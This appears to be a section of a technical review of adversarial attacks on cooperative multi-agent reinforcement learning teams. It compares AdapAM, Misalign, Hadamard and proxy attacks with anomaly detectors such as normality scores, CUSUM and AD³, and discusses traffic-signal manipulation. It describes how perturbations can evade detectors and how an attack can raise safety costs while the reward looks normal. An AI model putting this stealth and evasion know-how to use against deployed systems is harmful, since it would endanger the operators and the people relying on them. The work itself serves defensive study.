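Chen and colleagues' other measure of stealth uses a detector from *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023). Agents monitor their teammates' actions, not their observations, and raise an alarm when a teammate acts in a way they did not predict. This can work whether the attacker has altered the teammate's observations or taken over its actions.

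Each observer i has a recurrent neural network for each teammate j. From the observer's own observations so far, the network predicts a probability p(a) for every action a the teammate might take next. Kazari and colleagues train these networks on 20,000 episodes of normal play, after the team itself has finished training. When the teammate acts, the observer computes a *normality score*:

$$z_t = \log \frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)}.$$

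The score is zero if the teammate takes the action the observer rated most likely, and negative otherwise. Suppose the observer gives a marine a probability of 0.6 of shooting the nearest enemy, 0.3 of shooting another and 0.01 of retreating. These actions score 0, −0.69 and −4.09 respectively. Dividing by the largest probability prevents the detector from penalising a teammate merely for being hard to predict. If five actions are equally likely, each has a probability of only 0.2 but still scores 0.

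The observer averages these scores over the whole episode so far or over a window of recent steps, and raises an alarm if the average falls below a threshold. If one action in ten is a retreat and the rest are expected, the average is −0.41. With five retreats in ten, it is −2.05. A lower threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more attacks.

Kazari and colleagues evaluate the detector by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked episode as more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against Lin's original attack, the detector scored 0.999 on two StarCraft maps, 0.960 in a particle task where agents chase prey, and 0.873 in Level-Based Foraging. On the map MMM, where a battle can last 150 steps, it detected the attack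 in fewer than ten steps on average, with a false alarm rate close to zero.

These results come from an easier problem than a real team would face. In each test, Kazari and colleagues chose one agent as the victim for the whole episode, and the other agents monitored only that one. A real team would have to monitor every agent, since it wouldn't know which one the attacker had chosen. If each of 27 agents monitored the other 26, the team would need 702 predictors, each of which could raise a false alarm.

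The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Chen and colleagues, who report much lower scores for the same detector against the same attack. An AUC of 0.999 means that some threshold separates attacked from normal episodes almost perfectly. But on their four StarCraft maps, Chen and colleagues report scores between 0.61 and 0.69 for Lin's attack, where 1 is perfect. The milder version of the attack could be part of the reason, and so could the way Chen and colleagues count detections.

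### How F1 depends on the number of agents attacked

Chen and colleagues report the detector's F1 score, which combines its precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and its recall (the share of attacks it catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where TP is the number of correct alarms, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed attacks. A lower F1 is better for the attacker. AdapAM's lies between 0.36 and 0.71 and MASafe's between 0.82 and 0.92. AdapAM has the lowest score of the five attacks on every task.

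F1 also depends on how many agents the attacker affects, even if the detector judges each one equally well. For example, a detector that catches 80% of attacked agents and wrongly flags 5% of the others will have a higher F1 when a larger share of the agents is attacked.

| Agents attacked | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 27 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
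| All of 8 or 27 | 80% of agents | 0 | 20% of agents | 0.89 |

An attack on all agents gets a high F1 score and an attack on one agent in a large team gets a low one, whatever the agents' actions look like. When one of 27 agents is attacked, the other 26 produce more false alarms than there are victims. When every agent is attacked, false alarms are impossible, so even a useless detector that flags everyone would score a perfect 1.

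This applies if Chen and colleagues counted alarms agent by agent. They don't make clear whether they did, but their figures fit that reading. AdapAM's F1 falls from 0.59 with 8 agents to 0.57 with 9, 0.39 with 24 and 0.36 with 27, while MASafe's is slightly higher in the two largest battles than in the smaller ones.

It is possible to remove most of this effect by assuming a false alarm rate and working backwards to the share of victims the detector caught. The rate cannot be 5%, because then even a detector that caught every victim would score at most 0.61 with one of 27 agents attacked, and AMI's score there is 0.65. At 2%, the figures come out like this:

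| Attack | F1, 8m | F1, 27m_vs_30m | Implied share caught, 8m | Implied share caught, 27m_vs_30m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdapAM | 0.59 | 0.36 | 48% | 33% |
| Lin | 0.69 | 0.62 | 60% | 68% |
| AMI | 0.77 | 0.65 | 71% | 73% |
| MASafe | 0.86 | 0.91 | 75% | 83% |

On this reading, much of the F1 gap between MASafe and the attacks on a single agent comes from the number of agents attacked. In the 27-marine battle, MASafe's F1 is 0.26 higher than AMI's, but the detector catches only ten percentage points more of its victims. AdapAM, AMI and Lin all affect one agent per step, so the number of agents attacked cannot explain AdapAM's advantage over the other two. AdapAM therefore seems harder for this detector to catch.

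The likely reason is that the detector averages each agent's scores over time. Evidence against a fixed victim accumulates, but when the victim changes, each agent's average mixes a few odd actions with many normal ones. AdapAM's low F1 may therefore show mainly that a detector built for one fixed victim is unsuitable for measuring an attack whose victim changes. A fairer test would also add up the whole team's scores at each step, so that an odd action would count no matter which agent took it. Failed perturbations would lower the F1 too, since the detector can't detect an attack on an agent that keeps its usual action.

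If Chen and colleagues counted whole episodes instead, their F1 scores would be strangely low. With equal numbers of attacked and normal episodes, a detector that always raises an alarm has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. AdapAM's F1 is below 0.67 on six of the eight tasks, so one would first suspect a badly chosen threshold. Chen and colleagues report neither the threshold nor the false alarm rate. They could have avoided both problems by stating what counts as one detection and reporting an AUC for each attack, which doesn't depend on a single threshold.

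### Judging whole episodes

A team's operator may only need to know that something is wrong, not which agent the attacker has misled. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector of this kind for single agents. It relies on regular patterns in an agent's consecutive actions. For instance, an agent that has just moved up in Pong has a fairly stable probability of moving up again.

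The detector, AD³, uses normal games to build a table of how often each action follows another. During a new game, it builds a second table and compares it with the first using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It ignores the first steps, when the new table is based on too few actions, and raises an alarm if the divergence is above a threshold for a large enough share of a time window.

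Tekgul and colleagues tested AD³ against five attacks on agents trained with three algorithms. It had perfect precision and recall in every test in Pong and in 12 of 15 in Freeway. It did worse in Breakout because attacked games often ended before it had recorded enough actions. The same problem could arise in a team task if the attack causes a quick defeat. They also note that they designed AD³ for perturbations applied throughout an episode, so its perfect scores don't extend to attacks that perturb only some steps. If an attacker keeps switching victims within a team, each agent is attacked at only some steps, even if the attacker acts at every step.

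Whole-episode detection also makes false alarms harder to control in a large team. If an operator runs a separate detector for each of 27 agents and each detector wrongly flags 5% of normal episodes, at least one will raise a false alarm in 75% of normal episodes, assuming their errors are independent. Reducing that to 5% would require each detector to flag only about 0.2% of normal episodes. Real detectors' errors would probably be correlated, since all the agents are in the same battle, which would make the problem somewhat milder.

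### A running total instead of an average

A later detector by the same group addresses the weakness of plain averages. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents with continuous actions, such as the forces a robot applies to its joints. The observer now predicts a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and the normality score becomes

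$$z_t = -\tfrac12 (a_t-\mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} (a_t-\mu_t).$$

The score is −½ times the squared distance between the actual and predicted action, measured in units of the prediction's uncertainty. If the prediction is right and the action has d components, this squared distance has a mean of d and a variance of 2d. The score therefore has a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2 at every step, even though the prediction changes, and an attack shows up as a shift away from that mean.

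To find such a shift, the detector uses a running total called CUSUM:

$$c_t = \max\!\Big(0,\; c_{t-1} + \frac{m - z_t}{\sigma} - w\Big),$$

where m and σ are the score's normal mean and standard deviation and w is an allowance for ordinary variation. For a walking robot with four action components, m is −2 and σ is about 1.41. With w = 0.5, a score of −6 adds 2.33 to the total, while a normal score of −2 takes off 0.5, though the total never falls below zero. A short burst of odd actions therefore stands out even after a long normal stretch, which would dilute it in an average over the whole episode. (A second total watches for scores that are suspiciously *high*.) When the attacker made one walking robot act at random, the running total had an AUC of 0.995, against 0.68 for an average over a window.

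This detector scored at least 0.993 in all four test environments against the most damaging attack, in which a trained attacker controls one agent's actions. Kazari and colleagues tried two victims at once in two of the environments. They counted a detection only if the detector found both, and it still scored at least 0.997 against this attack. The victims again stayed the same throughout, so neither detector's designers have tested it on an attack whose victim changes from step to step.

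In one pursuit game tested by Kazari and colleagues, the team's reward fell from 37.6 to 26.7 under the most damaging attack and to 30.4 when one agent acted at random. The random actions did two thirds as much damage, but the detector's AUC for them was only 0.677, not far above guessing. This casts some doubt on the paper's conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape the detector.

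To estimate the worst case, Kazari and colleagues tested their 2023 detector against attackers trained with knowledge of it. In StarCraft and the chasing task, the attacks that were harder to detect also did less damage. But in Level-Based Foraging, one attack did as much damage as their strongest, and the detector caught it only about 20% of the time. They suggest that the agents' observations there may overlap too little for one agent to judge another, or that the task may need such precise cooperation that a small deviation ruins it. A detector's score against attackers that ignore it is therefore an optimistic estimate. Chen and colleagues report only one F1 score per task and no curve relating damage to detection, so their results don't show how much damage or detection to expect under other conditions.

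### Looking at the inputs instead

All these detectors monitor actions, but AdapAM tampers with observations, so the victim, or a monitor attached to it, could check its own input. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) does this for single agents. For each action the agent can choose, the method fits a Gaussian distribution to the values in the last hidden layer of the agent's network. It flags an observation if its values are too far from all of the distributions.

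Kazari and colleagues adapted a later version of this method to teams and found it nearly useless, with AUCs between 0.5 and 0.61. But in their test the attacker changed the victim's actions, and the other agents looked for anomalies in their own observations, which nobody had altered. The result doesn't show how well the method would work on the victim's falsified input. Chen and colleagues didn't test any detector of this kind, so their claim that the proxies make it easy to craft "undetectable perturbations" has no direct support. Their perturbations are, however, smaller than those of the rival attacks, and the resulting actions are harder for one detector to recognise.

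### Harm that the reward doesn't show

A much simpler way to notice AdapAM is to look at the results. If a team that normally wins every battle suddenly loses all of them, the change is obvious without a statistical test. This check can't prevent the first losses, so it doesn't help where a single failure is unacceptable, but it limits how long such an attack could go unnoticed.

An attack can cause harm that does not affect how well the agents perform their task. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* measures harm as *safety cost*, which the environment records separately from reward. In one task, six agents control two simulated robot hands that must turn objects around. The reward depends on how well they do this, and the safety cost rises by 1 at every step in which a particular finger bends beyond its permitted range. An attack can make the finger bend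 too far while the agents still complete the task.

The study counts an attack as effective if it raises the safety cost, and as stealthy if the average reward stays at least as high as without the attack. Its MinMax Attack, which needs full access to the policies and critics, met both conditions. The results below are for two teams trained with different safety methods, MAPPO-Lag and MACPO. The attacks misled three of the six agents and changed each feature by up to 0.06. Max-Cost is a rival attack that follows the gradient of the predicted safety cost, and MinMax-C is the version of the MinMax Attack that also targets the predicted safety cost. The ± values are standard deviations.

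| Team | Attack | Reward | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | None | 618.7 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lag | Random noise | 597.4 ± 46.5 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lag | Max-Cost | 623.5 ± 41.0 | 18.6 ± 9.3 |
| MAPPO-Lag | MinMax-C | 626.6 ± 37.3 | 21.4 ± 9.6 |
| MACPO | None | 526.3 | 66.1 |
| MACPO | Random noise | 497.4 ± 55.1 | 128.8 ± 45.9 |
| MACPO | Max-Cost | 528.0 ± 51.5 | 122.6 ± 38.6 |
| MACPO | MinMax-C | 537.6 ± 67.2 | 129.8 ± 41.5 |

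For the MAPPO-Lag team, a monitor that tracked only reward would have detected no problem while the safety cost rose from zero to 21.4. Random noise of the same size had no effect on safety, so the choice of perturbation clearly mattered. It hardly mattered for the MACPO team, where noise almost doubled the safety cost, to within one point of the MinMax Attack, and the main difference was a somewhat lower reward. Whether a sophisticated attack beats noise can thus depend on how the team was trained, which is another reason to want a noise control in the AdapAM experiments.

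An attack can raise both reward and safety cost, because riskier behaviour sometimes earns more reward and safety training discourages it. In a task where six agents jointly control a running robot, the attack that harmed safety most was a version that aimed for high reward.

The study also derives an upper bound on the extra safety cost from misleading m agents for one step. The bound grows in proportion to the perturbation budget ε and to the square of m, which suggests that misleading more agents could be worse than changing each observation more. The measured costs grew more slowly than the square of m. For the MAPPO-Lag team, they were 8.3, 10.7 and 21.4 with one, two and three agents misled, whereas growth with the square would give a ratio of 1 to 4 to 9. A larger ε did not always raise the cost either. With two or three agents misled, one team's safety suffered most at an ε of around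 0.06 and less at larger values.

In this study, "stealthy" means only that the reward stayed normal. The experiments include no detector that checks actions or observations, and such a detector might easily flag an attack that bends a finger too far. The study proposes a monitor that compares the safety cost predicted by the team's critic with the actual cost, and treats a rising cost under a normal reward as a warning sign. AdapAM's reported results don't include safety cost, so they don't show whether its victims did anything dangerous while losing.

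## Attacks that need no copy: Misalign and Hadamard

To train a copy of the agents, an attacker has to record both their observations and their actions. Andam and colleagues ask how much harm an attacker can do without recording the actions. Their main attack, Misalign, uses only observations, and their Hadamard attack uses no recordings at all. Earlier versions of the paper call Misalign the "Align attack". In many of their tests, these attacks did about as much damage as an attack through a copy, or more, but Andam and colleagues chose a weak copy attack for the comparison.

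### Making agents disagree

Suppose two marines both shoot whichever enemy has less health, and the two enemies in range are at 0.40 and 0.45 of full health. Both marines shoot the first enemy. If an attacker raises the first number by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05 in one marine's observation, that marine shoots the other enemy and the team no longer concentrates its fire. Each marine still acts sensibly given what it observes. An attacker with a budget of ε can reverse the order only if the two values are less than 2ε apart, so the attack works only on close decisions.

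A Misalign attacker doesn't need to know about focus fire. The attacker trains a network f_θ to predict each agent's observation o_i from o_{−i}, the observations of all the other agents. The loss is the average squared error over the n agents:

$$J(\mathbf{o};\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_\theta(o_{-i})-o_i\big)^2 .$$

During preparation, the attacker adjusts θ to make J small on recordings of normal play. During the attack, θ stays fixed and the attacker changes the observations to make J large:

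$$\delta=\arg\max_{\delta}\,J(\mathbf{o}+\delta;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

The perturbation enters this formula twice, because each altered observation is both a target the network predicts and part of its input for predicting the others. For example, if two agents each observe one number and the network predicts that each observes the same number as its teammate, true values of 0.52 and 0.50 give J = 0.02² = 0.0004. The gradient pushes the higher value up and the lower one down, so a budget of 0.05 changes them to 0.57 and 0.45, and J rises to 0.12² = 0.0144, 36 times as large.

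If the two values had been identical, the gradient would have been zero, and the search, which starts from the true observations, would not have moved. This probably matters little in practice, since Andam and colleagues also tried starting the search from a pattern that already made the agents disagree and saw no substantial improvement.

The closest single-agent precedent is the "psychic" proxy of Inkawhich and colleagues, though it predicted the next frame and not a teammate's view.

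The attacker computes J on their own network, so its gradient is exact and the problem of transfer from proxy to agent does not arise. The attack instead relies on the assumption that disagreement harms the team. But J may rise steeply because of a feature that the policies ignore, in which case no agent changes its action. A proxy trained on actions carries at least some information about which features matter to the agents.

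### How little data the attack needs

In the main experiments, the attacker recorded 5,000 steps. Andam and colleagues also tried amounts from 1,000 to 100,000 steps and found no visible gain from more data. If StarCraft battles lasted 150 steps each, 1,000 steps would be about seven battles. Recording doesn't disturb the team, so it doesn't show in the team's results. AdapAM's selection policy, by contrast, has to learn from the losses it causes.

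So little data may be enough partly because each step provides a training example for every agent. On the StarCraft map with 27 marines, 1,000 steps give 27,000 examples, although each is hard because the network must predict 285 numbers from 26 × 285 = 7,410 inputs. The attacker may also not need accurate predictions. Projected gradient descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a rough network can be good enough if it gets most of the signs right.

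Misalign needs far fewer samples than earlier methods, though the difference is smaller than the paper's comparison with "millions" of samples implies. Pham and colleagues' model needed 200,000 samples, 200 times as many as Misalign's.

Andam and colleagues compared three designs for the prediction network. A recurrent network, which has memory, usually did the most damage. Its lead was large in the warehouse, where each robot sees only its surroundings and earlier observations contain information about what is now out of sight. A plain feedforward network and a transformer did about equally well. A single gradient step was often nearly as effective as ten, so an attacker could compute the perturbations quickly enough to use them in real time.

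### Choosing whom to attack

By default, Misalign alters the observations of every agent. An attacker who can alter only m of them picks the set of agents whose observations the network predicts best:

$$\mathcal M=\arg\min_{|\mathcal S|=m}\ \sum_{i\in\mathcal S}\big(f_\theta(o_{-i})-o_i\big)^2 .$$

The reasoning is that agents with well-aligned observations are most likely to be coordinating. Each term of the sum depends on one agent's error, so the attacker can simply choose the m agents with the lowest errors instead of searching through combinations.

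This simple rule can pick agents that don't depend on one another, because it selects only for agents whose views the rest of the team can predict. Suppose agents A and B work together in one corner with errors of 0.01 and 0.03, while C and D work together in another with errors of 0.02 and 0.04. For m = 2, the rule picks A and C because they have the lowest errors, even though they don't work together.

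To test the rule separately from the perturbations, the researchers applied the same Hadamard perturbations, described below, to agents chosen by the rule and to agents chosen at random. The rule's choices lowered the team's return (its total reward over an episode) by more than random choices did. The average difference, in percentage points of the team's normal return, was 11.5 in foraging, 6.18 in the warehouse and 6.28 in StarCraft. The AdapAM experiments lack this sort of comparison. The results are reasonable evidence that the choice of victim matters even when the attacker has learned nothing about rewards.

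The gain varied a lot between tasks. It reached 57.69 points in one cooperative foraging task with two of three agents attacked. On 10m_vs_11m with seven of ten marines attacked, it was 14.35 points at a budget of 0.05, but the random choice did slightly better at 0.15.

### A pattern that requires reading nothing

The Hadamard attack aims at the same disagreement without a prediction network. If two agents have to meet at a target, an attacker could shift the target's apparent position in a different direction for each of them. Opposite directions would work for two agents, but three agents can't all be shifted in directions opposite to one another. Andam and colleagues therefore use perpendicular directions, which are available for as many agents as there are dimensions. The perturbations have to satisfy

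$$\delta_i^\top\delta_j=0\ \text{ for } i\ne j,\qquad \|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .$$

It is easy to meet either condition alone. A Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all +1 or −1 and whose rows are mutually perpendicular, meets both once the attacker multiplies it by ε. The researchers build it by Sylvester's construction, which doubles the size at each step:

$$H_1=(1),\qquad H_{2k}=\begin{pmatrix}H_k&H_k\\H_k&-H_k\end{pmatrix}.$$

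For two agents with four features each, the attacker builds the 4×4 matrix and keeps two rows:

$$\boldsymbol\delta=\varepsilon\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The dot product of the rows is ε²(1 − 1 + 1 − 1) = 0. If the four features are the horizontal and vertical positions of two targets, the first agent sees both targets shifted up and to the right, and the second sees them shifted down and to the right. The agents agree on the horizontal positions but differ by 2ε on the vertical ones.

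The construction only produces sizes that are powers of two, so the attacker uses the largest one that fits and leaves the remaining features unchanged. In the foraging tasks with three agents, the pattern covers only 8 of the 15 numbers in an observation. In the warehouse, it covers 64 of 71 or 256 of 351, depending on how far the robots see. Which features it leaves out depends only on the order in which the environment lists them.

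Perpendicular rows do not guarantee a harmful change. In the earlier two-number example, the real agent took action A when x₁ − x₂ was positive. Raising both numbers by ε leaves that difference unchanged. The first row of the matrix likewise preserves differences between features, so it has no effect on an agent that relies only on those differences. An attacker who reads nothing can't tell in advance that the change will be harmless.

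An attacker can create more disagreement than orthogonal rows do. Two orthogonal rows of this kind differ in half of their entries. With three agents, an attacker could make two of the three pairs disagree on every feature, and with four agents, four of the six pairs. The advantage shrinks as the team grows, and with 27 agents the largest possible share of disagreeing pairs is about 52%.

### The 22 tasks

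The experiments cover ten Level-Based Foraging tasks, six warehouse tasks and six StarCraft battles. In some foraging tasks agents see the whole grid, and in others they see only one or two squares around themselves. There are also "coop" versions, in which all the agents have to surround the food at the same time. The warehouse robots see an area of 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 squares. Three of the StarCraft battles, with five units a side, come from SMACv2, where teams can't win by repeating a memorised sequence of actions.

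Andam and colleagues trained teams with MAPPO and QMIX, except in the warehouse, where QMIX performs poorly and they used only MAPPO. The main results are for MAPPO. Misalign affected both kinds of team almost equally in foraging, but it hurt QMIX teams more in StarCraft at larger budgets.

The result for each condition is the interquartile mean of the returns from 50 episodes, which is the average after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. This keeps a few unusual episodes from distorting the result, but it also hides rare disasters. An attack that completely ruined 10 of the 50 episodes and had no effect on the others would barely change the interquartile mean, even though those failures would matter to the team's operator.

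Removing 12 episodes from each end leaves a small sample of 26, so one episode is 3.8% of it. In the cooperative foraging task with the 57.69-point gain, the reported gain from choosing a single victim well was 3.84 points at two budgets, which looks like the result of one episode. Differences of a few points in these experiments mean little.

For comparison, the researchers used a white-box attack and four kinds of random noise: uniform, normal, one-sided (exponential), and noise that drifts gradually over time. At each setting they report only the most damaging kind of noise, which is a stricter test than the usual comparison with uniform noise. They also used the white-box attack to choose budgets, because when random noise does more damage than exact gradients, the budget is too large to separate good attacks from bad ones.

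Misalign did consistent damage in all six StarCraft battles. Hadamard was hardly better than the best noise in several of them, but it often matched or beat Misalign in foraging and the warehouse, even though an attacker using Hadamard reads nothing.

### Is it the disagreement that does the damage?

Both attacks hurt teams most in the cooperative foraging tasks. This is consistent with disagreement being the cause, but any disturbance should do more harm in these tasks because the team needs all three agents to act correctly. If each agent independently makes a mistake 20% of the time, all three act correctly only 51% of the time.

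Hadamard may also beat noise mainly because its changes are larger, rather than because its rows are perpendicular. Uniform noise between −ε and ε changes a feature by ε/2 on average, while the Hadamard pattern changes every feature it covers by the full ε. If an attacker instead chose plus or minus ε at random for each feature, two agents' perturbations would already be close to perpendicular when observations have many features. The cosine between them would typically be about 0.35 with 8 features, 0.13 with 64 and 0.06 with 256. Exact orthogonality could therefore matter in foraging, where observations are shorter, but hardly in the warehouse, where Hadamard also did well.

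A direct test would be to give every agent the same row of the matrix. The perturbations would be just as large and regular, but they would no longer push the agents' views apart. If the team still lost as much reward, disagreement would not explain the loss.

### Misalign and Hadamard against an imitated copy

The revised paper adds an attack through a proxy. The attacker records observations and actions for 5,000 steps, trains a copy by imitation, and computes perturbations that make the copy less likely to take its preferred action.

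In six of the ten foraging tasks, Misalign or Hadamard matched or beat this imitation attack, and in the warehouse they came close to it. In StarCraft, Misalign did more damage than imitation at many budgets, except in protoss_5_vs_5. Being unable to see the agents' actions therefore weakens an attacker much less than one might expect, at least compared with this kind of imitation. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) reports a similar result in a simulation of a single traffic signal, where a rule that used no knowledge of the controller did as much damage as an imitated copy.

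But the imitation attack is untargeted: it discourages the best action without controlling which action replaces it. Lin and colleagues' StarCraft results showed that such an attack can do far less harm than one that steers the victim toward a harmful action. AdapAM, like Lin's attack, uses learned target actions, and Chen and colleagues also use learning to choose the victim. The comparison with imitation therefore doesn't test a targeted proxy attack of this kind, and it can't show that copies are useless to an attacker who knows which actions would hurt the team.

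The amount of data also favours Misalign. Giving both attacks the same 5,000 steps seems fair, but Misalign gains nothing visible from more than 1,000, while a copy may still be improving. Even in CartPole, with its four input numbers, perturbations from Behzadan and Hsu's copy of a DQN agent transferred far more often when the copy had 5,000 recorded steps to learn from instead of 1,000. A StarCraft agent receives between 82 and 285 numbers in these tests. (If teammates share a policy, the attacker gets one example per agent at each step, which helps.)

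Settling the matter would require plotting the imitation attack's damage against the amount of data, as the researchers did for Misalign, and adding a version with target actions. The present comparison supports only the narrower conclusion that an attacker with a short recording and no idea which actions are harmful loses little by not knowing the actions.

### When agents see little, or the attacker reaches few of them

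Misalign depends on predicting one agent's view from the others' views. Warehouse robots with a 3×3 field of view rarely see the same thing, and there Hadamard did more damage than Misalign. The gap narrowed as the robots' view widened to 7×7, which gave the network more shared information to learn from. Hadamard also did at least as much damage as Misalign in most of the foraging tasks with a limited view.

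Andam and colleagues argue that agents without overlapping views still share beliefs about their environment, which an attacker can disrupt. That may be true of a team whose agents have memory and are used to cooperating. But when two robots observe different shelves, it is unclear what it would mean for their observations to disagree. A simpler explanation is that the perturbations just confuse each robot separately.

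In several tasks, Hadamard did more damage than Misalign when both attacked the full team, but Misalign did more when they could alter only a few agents' observations. Misalign stayed effective as long as it reached at least half of the agents, while Hadamard lost more of its effect as the number fell. This must be partly because Misalign chose its victims with the prediction network and Hadamard chose them at random. Disagreement is also harder to create with fewer victims, and with just one, the attacker can only make that agent's view differ from everyone else's.

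To run Misalign, the attacker has to read every agent's observation, because the network uses all of them to judge whether one agent fits the rest. An attacker who can read only one robot's observations could not run it. Hadamard doesn't require reading any observations, but the attacker must be able to alter the victims' inputs. Its fixed offset resembles the error of a badly calibrated sensor, so ordinary faults might cause similar damage without any attacker.

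### Delay as a measure of harm

A weak attacker may be unable to stop a team from finishing its task but may still slow it down, making it use more energy and computing time. Andam and colleagues therefore measured how much longer foraging episodes last under Misalign. At worst, episodes lasted 285.8% longer, nearly four times their normal length.

| Foraging task | What each agent sees | Increase at ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.75 |
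|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | Whole grid | 5.94% | 75.93% | 285.80% |
| 8×8, cooperative | Whole grid | 10.59% | 188.56% | 226.80% |
| 8×8 | Two squares around it | 5.17% | 44.26% | 72.24% |
| 8×8, cooperative | Two squares around it | 9.59% | 152.49% | 170.86% |
| 8×8 | One square around it | 1.30% | 3.63% | 12.18% |
| 10×10 | Whole grid | 0.66% | 29.41% | 110.93% |
| 10×10 | One square around it | −5.68% | 7.94% | 22.88% |

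The worst case needed the largest budget, 0.75. That is less than one square if the coordinates count grid squares, but most of the grid if they run from 0 to 1. With a budget of 0.1, the delays were small, and on one 10×10 task the attacked team finished slightly sooner.

The time limit may explain why Misalign appears in the table to barely affect agents that see only one square. On three of the 8×8 tasks, the increase in episode length was exactly the same at a budget of 0.5 as at 0.75, which suggests that nearly every episode had reached the limit. On the 8×8 task with a one-square view, the increase also levelled off, at about 12%. If those episodes had reached the limit too, the unattacked team was already using about 89% of the available time, and no attack could have slowed it much further. The percentage increase depends on how fast the team normally is, so it is a poor way to compare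 tasks. The share of episodes that run out of time would be easier to interpret.

Episode length is a useful second measure only where an episode normally ends because the agents have completed their task. A foraging team finishes when it has collected the food, so a longer episode is worse. In StarCraft, a team can also finish early by losing.

### Detection

Andam and colleagues left detectability for future work, though they note that altering every agent may make an attack less stealthy. Chen and colleagues ran a detector against AdapAM, but no comparable figure exists for these attacks.

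Misalign could be unusually easy to detect. A team's operator has all the observations the attacker has and more, so the operator could train the same kind of prediction network and raise an alarm when its error J, which Misalign is designed to increase, becomes abnormally high. An attacker who expected such a monitor would have to keep J within its normal range, which would sacrifice much of the attack's intended effect. The monitor would be least reliable where the agents' views hardly overlap, which is also where Misalign works less well than Hadamard.

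Hadamard has a different weakness, which is that each affected feature has a constant offset if the pattern stays the same throughout an episode. An operator can find this offset by averaging over time. If a feature normally takes only the values 0 and 1, an operator could detect the offset after a single step, unless the attacker or the sensor rounds the value.

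## What a copy adds in a traffic-signal simulation

Andam and colleagues compared attacks that work in quite different ways, so it is hard to tell how much a copy contributes. Saleh and colleagues kept the attacker's powers nearly constant and varied what the attacker knew. Their main comparison uses one trained controller at one simulated road junction, so it can't show how one misled agent affects its teammates.

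The simulation reproduces a real junction in Cologne, where four roads meet and the signals control two incoming lanes on each. Every ten seconds the controller, a policy trained with PPO, receives the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time for each of the eight lanes, 16 numbers in all. It then picks one of eight combinations of green lights. The attacker can only raise the two queue lengths for one road, by up to ten vehicles per lane in most of the results. The controller divides queue lengths by 40, so this limit is an ε of 0.25.

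### Five attackers with the same limit

Two of the attackers train proxies to imitate the controller. One proxy receives only the four numbers for the attacker's own road and predicts the controller's choice correctly 79% of the time. The other receives all 16 numbers and is correct 99% of the time. A third attacker has the controller's real gradients. The last two attackers have no model. One always raises both queue lengths to the limit, and the other raises them by random amounts.

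The table gives the average waiting time of all vehicles in the simulation, calculated from the true traffic. The ± values are standard deviations over eight runs with different random traffic.

| Attacker | Steps attacked | Wait, limit of 10 vehicles per lane | Wait, limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Proxy with a partial view (79% accurate) | 77% | 15.4 ± 0.4 s | 27.2 ± 1.0 s |
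| Proxy with the full view (99% accurate) | not given | 16.7 ± 1.0 s | 26.7 ± 2.1 s |
| Real gradients (separate run) | not given | about 17 s | not given |
| Fixed rule, no model | 100% | 17.5 ± 2.2 s | 28.4 ± 3.6 s |
| Random increases, no model | 100% | 9.8 ± 0.3 s | 16.2 ± 2.0 s |

The fixed rule did at least as much damage as either proxy. The figure for real gradients comes from a separate set of ten runs. The partial-view proxy reached 16.4 s in those runs, so even perfect knowledge of the controller added only about half a second.

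The two proxies also did similar damage, although Saleh and colleagues could not establish that they are equivalent. Their statistical test over 16 runs would have counted the proxies as equivalent if the difference was reliably under 2 seconds, but they did not meet that standard at either limit. The partial-view proxy did slightly less damage at the lower limit and perhaps slightly more at the higher one.

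### Why the fixed rule does as well

A signal controller gives more green time to longer queues, so anyone who knows its purpose can guess which way to change its inputs, and the attacker can only change them that way. This leaves little for gradient ascent on a proxy to determine. In these tests, its ten steps add up to one and a half times the limit, so if the gradient keeps its sign, each of the two numbers ends either at the limit or where it started. That allows four possible results, including no change, and the fixed rule always produces the one with both numbers at the limit.

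The two-number example from earlier shows the same effect. The real agent took action A when x₁ − x₂ was positive, and it observed (0.3, 0.1). Suppose the attacker may only raise x₂, by up to 0.24. An attacker using Proxy F, the good copy, would raise it by the full amount, which gives the real agent a margin of −0.04 and makes it take action B. A rule that always raises x₂ by the full amount makes the same change. Proxy G, which matched every recorded action but had misleading gradients, would lead the attacker to leave x₂ alone, so the attacker would do better with the rule, which needs no model, than with Proxy G.

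This also explains why imitation accuracy hardly matters at this junction, whereas in CartPole a copy's perturbations transferred far more often when it learned from more demonstrations. The partial-view proxy can't see the queues on the other three roads, so it presumably makes most of its errors when those queues determine the agent's choice. The attacker only needs the proxy to respond in the right direction to a longer queue on one road, and a copy that gets a fifth of the decisions wrong can still do that.

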